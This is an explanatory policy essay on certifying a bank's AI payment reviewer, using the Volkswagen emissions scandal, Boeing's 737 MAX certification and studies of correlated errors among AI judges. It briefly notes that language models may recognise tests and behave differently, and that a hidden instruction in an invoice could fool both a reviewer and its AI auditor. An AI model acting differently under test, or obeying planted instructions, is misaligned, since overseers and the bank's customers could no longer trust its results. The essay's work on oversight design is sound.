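Official tests can also give wrong results even when they are thorough and compulsory. For decades regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect these tests, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

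Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. California's regulator then ran its own tests, and Volkswagen spent more than a year explaining away the results. The company confessed in September 2015, only after the regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell its 2016 models, which the university had no power to do.

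In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told carmakers that it would add tests under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet, without saying which. In January 2017, it accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding emissions software in about 104,000 vehicles, which it had discovered through the extra testing. Two years later, Fiat Chrysler agreed to settle for roughly $800 million. This is probably the best evidence that unannounced tests can find violations that published tests miss.

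Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road, a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in real traffic with portable instruments on board. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2019 the German motoring association ADAC reported that diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxides than the previous generation.

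The British government's tests in 2016 help explain such a large drop. Recent diesels' emissions on the road averaged more than six times the laboratory limit, but the testers found no sign that other carmakers had cheated the way Volkswagen did. Those carmakers had apparently tuned their cars to the test conditions, and the emissions controls did much less outside them. An AI vendor that develops its model against a public benchmark can end up in the same position without intending to cheat.

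Before 2015 no national authority in the EU had looked for illegal software in cars, according to a European Parliament inquiry, although the Commission's own scientists had measured high emissions on the road years earlier. A later EU law requires countries to check cars already in use, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations.

A supervisor can test the payment reviewer under real conditions by checking live logs and sending unannounced test payments, much as a road test checks a car outside the laboratory. A demonstration at the bank's offices is not enough on its own, because language models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during one.

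### Boeing and delegated certification

In the Volkswagen case, the regulators at least ran or oversaw the tests, whereas Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. False readings set it off in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

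The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' staff decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. An inquiry by the House of Representatives' transport committee, which reported in September 2020, found that this arrangement had failed in several ways:

- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to a false MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a reaction within four seconds. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, and none of them told the agency.
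- Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and key FAA staff didn't know.
- In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the employees with delegated duties who replied had felt undue pressure.
- FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

In 2021 Boeing also admitted in a criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

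Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it and gives them an adviser at the agency. Manufacturers can face fines for interfering with them. The FAA must also review critical safety assumptions itself before it delegates the rest. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still use pay and lay-offs against these employees. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing final certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and let it resume on alternate weeks in September 2025.

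A supervisor that accepts the results of a bank's validators is delegating in much the same way, since the bank sets their pay. The supervisor could hardly do without them, but it could check the critical assumptions itself, as the FAA now has to. Boeing's fatal assumption was about how quickly people would react when the automation went wrong. A bank might wrongly assume that staff who receive 300 escalated payments a day will read each one.

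### Staff, speed and industry influence

Few people can test language models, and AI companies pay them far more than a supervisor can. The actuary Dorothy Andrews told the insurance commissioners in March that state regulators, like the insurers, need enough expertise to read the reports and follow up on them (NAIC). The FCA has dealt with this by bringing in Advai. That gets the work done sooner, but Advai sells AI testing to organisations, so a bank in the programme could later become a client.

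Testing may take fewer people than expected. If a supervisor tested 200 banks twice a year with 300 cases each, it would have 120,000 cases to score. If code could score 80% of the decisions and a person needed 10 minutes for each of the others, the scoring would take 4,000 hours a year, or between two and three full-time jobs. Writing good cases and arguing with banks about the results would take much longer, though a small central team could write the cases for every bank.

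Delay is a stronger objection to approval before use than to testing, because a supervisor can test a system after launch without holding it up. The FDA aims to decide on most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for applicants' answers. At that pace, a bank that changed its instructions every month would always have about three versions waiting, though plans approved in advance reduce the queue. Approval before use seems worth the wait only where a mistake is severe and hard to reverse, which is true of some medical devices and few payment decisions.

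Supervisors also come under the influence of the industries they oversee, and some have a formal duty to help them grow. Developing Singapore as a financial centre is one of MAS's legal objectives, and MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026) announced a body to speed up the adoption of new financial technology. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS worked with 24 industry partners on the risk-management toolkit that accompanies its guidelines. It makes sense to consult banks because they know their own systems, but it means that the firms under examination helped to describe good practice.

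Removing a supervisor's duty to promote its industry isn't enough to stop it from siding with the companies it oversees. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before FAA managers sided with Boeing. Publishing test results would probably do more, because a supervisor that reports how many systems it tested and how many failed has to explain a year with no failures.

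### Faulting a system the supervisor passed

A supervisor that has approved a system, or helped to design its tests, has a motive to doubt later reports that it is faulty. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate, and China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes. That may be true, but grounding the aircraft also meant admitting that the FAA should not have certified it.

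Private certifiers have the same problem, but they can sometimes be sued, as TÜV Rheinland was. Governments are harder to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that crash victims could not claim damages for the FAA's decision to check aircraft designs only in part. British law protects the FCA from most claims unless it acts in bad faith. A supervisor may therefore be less accountable for its errors than an auditor.

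American aviation has a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, has no part in approving aircraft and regularly criticises the FAA. No financial supervisor has an equivalent for AI. A cheaper measure is to assign retests to staff who weren't involved in passing the system. Approvals could also expire after a year, so that the supervisor has to decide again on new evidence and can refuse without having to revoke an approval.

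A supervisor that tests AI systems but never approves them mostly avoids this conflict. It can report that the payment reviewer failed 4 of 300 cases in March without contradicting anything it said before.

### Secret test cases from several banks

Hudson, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists problems with a bank's private tests, including that models may have memorised the cases and that experts must write and repeatedly revise cases to separate good models from bad ones. A supervisor could share that work among all the banks it oversees.

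A banking supervisor could require each of 20 banks to submit 100 difficult cases every quarter, meaning payments that the AI decided wrongly, that staff overruled, or that were nearly missed. After removing the customers' identities, the supervisor would have 2,000 new cases. It would then test each bank's AI on the other banks' cases from the previous quarter. A private auditor sees only its own clients' files, and its contracts usually forbid it to use one client's cases to test a rival.

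The banks' policies differ, so the supervisor would need more than one answer key. Under sanctions law, the right decision is the same at every bank. For internal rules, the supervisor could work out the right decision from the policy each bank had on file before the test. Approving a $600,000 payment with a high risk score might then be correct at one bank and a violation at another.

A few people at the bank, outside the AI team, would need to know about the test payments in advance so they could stop them before any money moved.

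Pooling also helps the supervisor find faults in a model that many banks share. Suppose a vendor's model makes a certain error once in 1,000 cases. A bank that runs 300 independent tests has a 26% chance of seeing it. If ten banks use the model and the supervisor runs 300 tests at each, the chance of seeing it at least once is 95%. The supervisor can then ask the vendor about it on behalf of all ten.

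If the vendor hosts the model, each test case stops being secret once it is used, because the test passes through the vendor's computers. The supervisor would have to replace used cases with new ones, much as LiveBench, a public benchmark that Hudson describes, adds new problems every month. This is easier for a supervisor than for most test writers, because the banks' mistakes provide a steady supply of material for new cases.

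Testing on difficult cases doesn't measure the violation rate in ordinary work, so the supervisor would need a random sample from each bank's logs as well. It would also hold sensitive material from every bank in one place. Removing names may not hide the identity of a company that made an unusual $40 million payment, and someone who stole the unused cases could sell them to any bank with an upcoming test.

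## Dividing the work among the four certifiers

Each of the four candidates needs something that another one has. Even a supervisor with secret test cases depends on the vendor to report when the model changes and on the bank to keep accurate logs.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Competence | Capacity | Accountability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Low; it profits from a pass | Full for the model; little for the bank's policy and files | Strong on the model, weak on the bank's rules | High; it can test every version | Contracts and consumer law, with small penalties so far |
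| Third-party auditor | Moderate at best if the client chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies; no settled qualification | Limited | May lose clients or a licence; usually has no contract with those who rely on the report |
| Supervisor | High, but lower once it has approved the system | Strong at the bank, weaker at the vendor | Strong on the rules; few staff can test AI | Low for full examinations, higher for sample tests | Answers to the legislature; hard to sue |
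| Standards body, with separate certifiers | Mixed; industry experts sit on the committees, and clients pay the certifiers | None for the standards body; documents and staff for the certifiers | Strong on methods and procedures; management-system certifiers don't test behaviour | One standard serves everyone; certifiers are scarce | Almost none for the standards body; courts have held a certifier liable |

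The vendor and the supervisor have nearly opposite strengths, so each could make up for much of what the other lacks, as long as they don't rely on the same evidence.

### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine existing systems, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It splits an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

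From these cases they derive three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the firm's claims are expensive to check, or the auditor will see sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. If the audit is less critical, find out who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. A large number of audits favours private firms.
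3. Give each part of the work to the kind of auditor whose strengths match.

An auditor that hopes its client will hire it again has a reason to be lenient, which matters more when a missed fault could be disastrous. Public bodies have less reason to be lenient but can't expand quickly. For the most advanced AI models, Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most of the rest, including audits of a developer's governance. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff under this arrangement.

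The evidence behind the steps is fairly weak. The researchers describe who audits what but don't measure whether the audits work, so following their logic could repeat an industry's mistakes. They class credit rating as one of the less critical cases, yet private agencies issued inflated ratings. Aviation ranks second of the nine for public involvement, yet the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

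Some of the measurements are crude too. To rate the potential harm from medical software, Stein and colleagues use the entry for an accident with dangerous goods in the British government's register of national risks. For online platforms, they use the entry for public disorder. Both entries have the same impact and likelihood, yet the researchers rate the harm from medical software high and the harm from platforms low. They also count only two public employees involved in American company audits, leaving out the PCAOB's more than 500 inspectors. This greatly understates the staff needed to oversee private auditors.

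One method for deciding who should audit an industry uses a scale from 1 to 3 that averages criticality with factors such as market concentration. Accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so the method can't settle who should audit it until people agree on how dangerous it is.

Stein and colleagues leave out audits of AI products, but their three steps lead to a sensible division of work for the bank's payment reviewer. A wrongly approved payment can do serious harm, though rarely on the scale of a plane crash. Logs make many of the decisions easy to check, and hundreds of banks would need audits. Private auditors could therefore collect most of the evidence, while the supervisor approves the criteria and rechecks a sample of the judgements. The supervisor should run the secret tests for sanctions breaches itself, since the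 test cases lose their value if they leak.

### What a second certifier adds

Two certifiers sound safer than one, but the gain depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives the chance that the second certifier also misses a fault that got past the first. The second certifier therefore catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the faults that the first one missed. With p at 30%:

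| Correlation ρ | Both miss the fault | Share of the first certifier's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 1, the bank pays for two audits and gets the protection of one.

Adding certifiers helps less when they are correlated. As with related test cases, n certifiers with correlation ρ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten certifiers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises this above two.

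AI judges, which certifiers may use to score thousands of decisions, can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

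Buying the second judge from a different company doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

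Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But independence alone doesn't make a panel accurate. A mixed panel of 11 leading and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Neither experiment involved auditing, so the exact correlations may not hold at a bank. But a certifier shouldn't treat agreement among several AI judges as strong confirmation unless it has measured how often they are wrong on the same cases.

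### Where shared mistakes come from

Certifiers who rely on the same records can all miss the same problem, however many there are and however independent they are of one another. Suppose the vendor's logging software drops every decision made while the customer database is down. If the bank's validators, the outside auditor and the supervisor all read the vendor's logs, all three will miss those decisions. In auditing Wirecard, EY similarly relied on documents that the company and its trustee supplied.

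Shared test sets cause the same problem. If the vendor writes 3,000 test cases with complete customer files, and the auditor and the supervisor both reuse them, neither learns what happens when half a file is missing. Certifiers can also share a misreading of the policy, for example if they all get their answer key from the same compliance officer.

An AI auditor may also run on the same model as the system it audits. If a hidden instruction in an invoice fools the payment reviewer, it will then probably fool the auditor too. The certifier may not know that the models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

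To break these links, the certifier could take payment records from the bank's own ledger instead of the vendor's logs, check the fixed thresholds with a few lines of code, and have people judge a sample of the rest. Code doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, although it will repeat any mistake in the data it reads.

### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way to report these links. The audit report would give three grades, each from 0 to 3, instead of calling an auditor independent or not.

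| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The AI system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or the provider |
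| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most the same cloud service | A provider that invents a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has a right of access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one weak point can let a bad system pass. If a supervisor appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor's AI runs on the payment reviewer's model and tools (0) and reads ordinary provider logs (1), the overall grade is 0. Switching to another company's model and separate tools would raise it to 1, and signed logs that an outsider has witnessed would then raise it to 2. If the vendor won't disclose what its system is built on, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

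This is more informative than the word "independent", but the three scales don't match one another exactly. By the proposal's calculations, an internal team that uses unrelated technology and the best records would find and report 51.6% of the type of fault it is worst at catching. An outside firm graded 2 on all three scales would manage only 45.8% by the same measure, even though its overall grade is 2 and the internal team's is 1. Averaged over all types of fault, the two perform about equally well. A buyer should therefore read all three grades.

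Ghanem and Al-Bander also give detection rates, but these come from a mathematical model with assumed parameters and were not measured in real audits. In the best-known result, an internal team whose AI comes from the same model family as the system would find and report 5.9% of the faults that the system missed and that are visible in the logs. The calculation assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a common cause, which implies a correlation of about 0.89. The second reviewer then catches 0.9 × (1 − 0.89), or 9.9%, of what the first missed. The team is assumed to report 60% of what it catches, which gives 5.9%.

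With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. For an outside firm with unrelated technology and the best records, the figure is 77.3%, but it drops to 45.8% if the technology is less independent than assumed. To replace these assumptions with evidence, researchers would have to plant known faults in working systems and count how many each kind of auditor finds.

The grades also don't show how much of the system's work the records cover. A perfectly signed log can still omit every payment made over a weekend. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation was complete, which cases it came from, and what it excludes and why.

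### Who attests to what at the bank

For the bank's payment reviewer, four claims need separate signatures.

| Claim | Who signs | Who checks the signer | What others can use it for | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the stated version and performs as described | The vendor | An auditor that several banks share | Choosing a model and planning the bank's own tests | A new model version or safety filter |
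| The deployed reviewer follows the bank's policy | An outside auditor that the bank didn't choose | The supervisor, by repeating a sample | Putting the tested version to the tested use | A new model, tool, data source, policy or use |
| The vendor and the bank control changes and record incidents | A certification body | An accreditation body | Deciding how closely to examine version histories | The yearly audit, a reorganisation or a serious incident |
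| The reviewer still follows the policy | The bank, every quarter | The supervisor, with unannounced test payments | Keeping the system running until the next sample | A breach of a critical rule, or a marked change in incoming files or decisions |

A standards body would write the methods for sampling and keeping records, and the supervisor would set the permitted error rates.

The bank signs the claim that the system still complies, because it holds the logs and can stop the system the same day. Its validators would do the testing, and its internal auditors would check whether that testing is rigorous. The Federal Reserve describes the same role for internal auditors with conventional models, and generally doesn't expect them to repeat the validators' work.

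Each party can rely on another's attestation only for what that attestation covers. If the vendor holds a management-system certificate, the outside auditor might spend less time on the vendor's version history, but shouldn't reduce the sample of payment decisions.

European financial rules already work somewhat like this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) covers outside technology services that support a firm's critical or important functions. It requires the firm to use its own internal audit or appoint an auditor. The firm can also use certificates, the vendor's audit reports and audits shared with other customers where appropriate, but it remains responsible. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists similar conditions from the European Banking Authority (EBA), including that a certificate must be current and cover the systems the bank considers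 important.

A change of use can require a retest even if the software stays the same. Suppose the bank starts sending payroll files to a reviewer that has only handled suppliers' invoices. The vendor's statement about the model and both process certificates are still true. But the auditor never tested payroll, so its attestation doesn't cover the new work. The bank's staff should decide those payments themselves until the auditor has tested a sample of payroll files.

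### A hospital's diagnostic device

A hospital that buys software to detect diabetic eye disease can rely on product approval much more than a bank can, because the software has the same medical purpose at every hospital, while each bank has its own payments policy. One careful review can therefore serve thousands of hospitals, which helps justify a large public staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 people at the FDA evaluate medical devices and that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the agency's audit teams.

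The manufacturer would run the clinical study and sign its results. The FDA, or a notified body in the EU, would judge whether the evidence supports the intended use. The hospital would then attest that it has installed the approved version correctly, that the software works on its own patients, and that staff act on the referrals.

The hospital needs to check the software on its own patients, because AI that reads scans well at one hospital may do worse at another. If the study found that the software detects 87% of cases, the hospital could run it on photographs of 100 patients whom specialists have already diagnosed with the disease. It should detect about 87. If it detects only 75, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, since a result that low would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

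A new camera, a different mix of patients, or an update outside the plan the regulator approved would trigger a retest. Later diagnoses would also reveal some of the software's mistakes, which rarely happens with payments.

### Duplicate audits and small firms

If 50 banks each paid $500,000 to audit the same vendor's model, they would spend $25 million. If they split the cost of a single audit, each would pay $10,000. Sharing an audit would also put less strain on the vendor. However, *Guidelines on outsourcing* (Rummel, 2019), a presentation on the EBA's rules, warns that auditors must avoid disrupting the vendor's other clients or exposing their data.

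The drawback is that if the one auditor misses a fault in the shared model, all 50 banks miss it. If the banks instead hired 50 independent auditors, each with a 30% miss rate, at least one would almost certainly find the fault, but the other banks would benefit only if somebody told them. Two shared auditors with separate test cases and tools are a reasonable compromise. They would cost each bank $20,000 and cut the chance of a miss from 30% to between 9% and 19.5%, if the correlation between their misses is no higher than 0.5.

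Sharing doesn't remove the cost of auditing each bank's own system. Faveri and Auld (2023) note in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* that an audit's fixed costs can create a barrier for small and medium-sized businesses. A $150,000 audit costs 3 cents per payment at a bank that handles 5 million payments a year, but $3 per payment at a bank that handles 50,000. The small bank can't save much by testing fewer cases, because the number of clean tests needed to support a given limit on the violation rate hardly depends on the bank's size.

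Small banks could adopt a common policy and a standard set-up of the payment reviewer, and have one auditor test that set-up for all of them. Each bank would then pay only to check its own settings, data and staff. The supervisor would have to examine the common policy with particular care, since a mistake in it would affect every bank that adopted it.

### When everyone relies on someone else

The supervisor may trust the bank's auditor, who trusts the vendor's certifier, who trusts the vendor's test report. All three would then depend on one test by the company that sells the model, though an outsider would see three separate checks on the payment reviewer.

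Certificates can also leave gaps between them. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. The certification company TÜV India had audited the facility against a code of conduct for social standards. As Faveri and Auld recount, the code didn't cover whether the building was structurally sound. At the bank, the vendor's auditor might test the model and the bank's auditor might test its decisions. Each might assume the other has checked the connection to the sanctions list.

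Knowing that someone else will check can also make people less careful. Suppose a careful certifier misses 30% of faults, but two certifiers who count on each other miss 60% each. Even if their mistakes are independent, together they miss 36%, which is more than one careful certifier would miss alone.

To prevent this, every attestation should list which evidence the signer examined directly and which it accepted from others. The supervisor could then trace each claim to a test and see when several certificates rely on the same test. It should also keep a list of the system's parts, including the connection to the sanctions list, with the name of the person responsible for each. The bank shouldn't switch the system on until every part has a named person.
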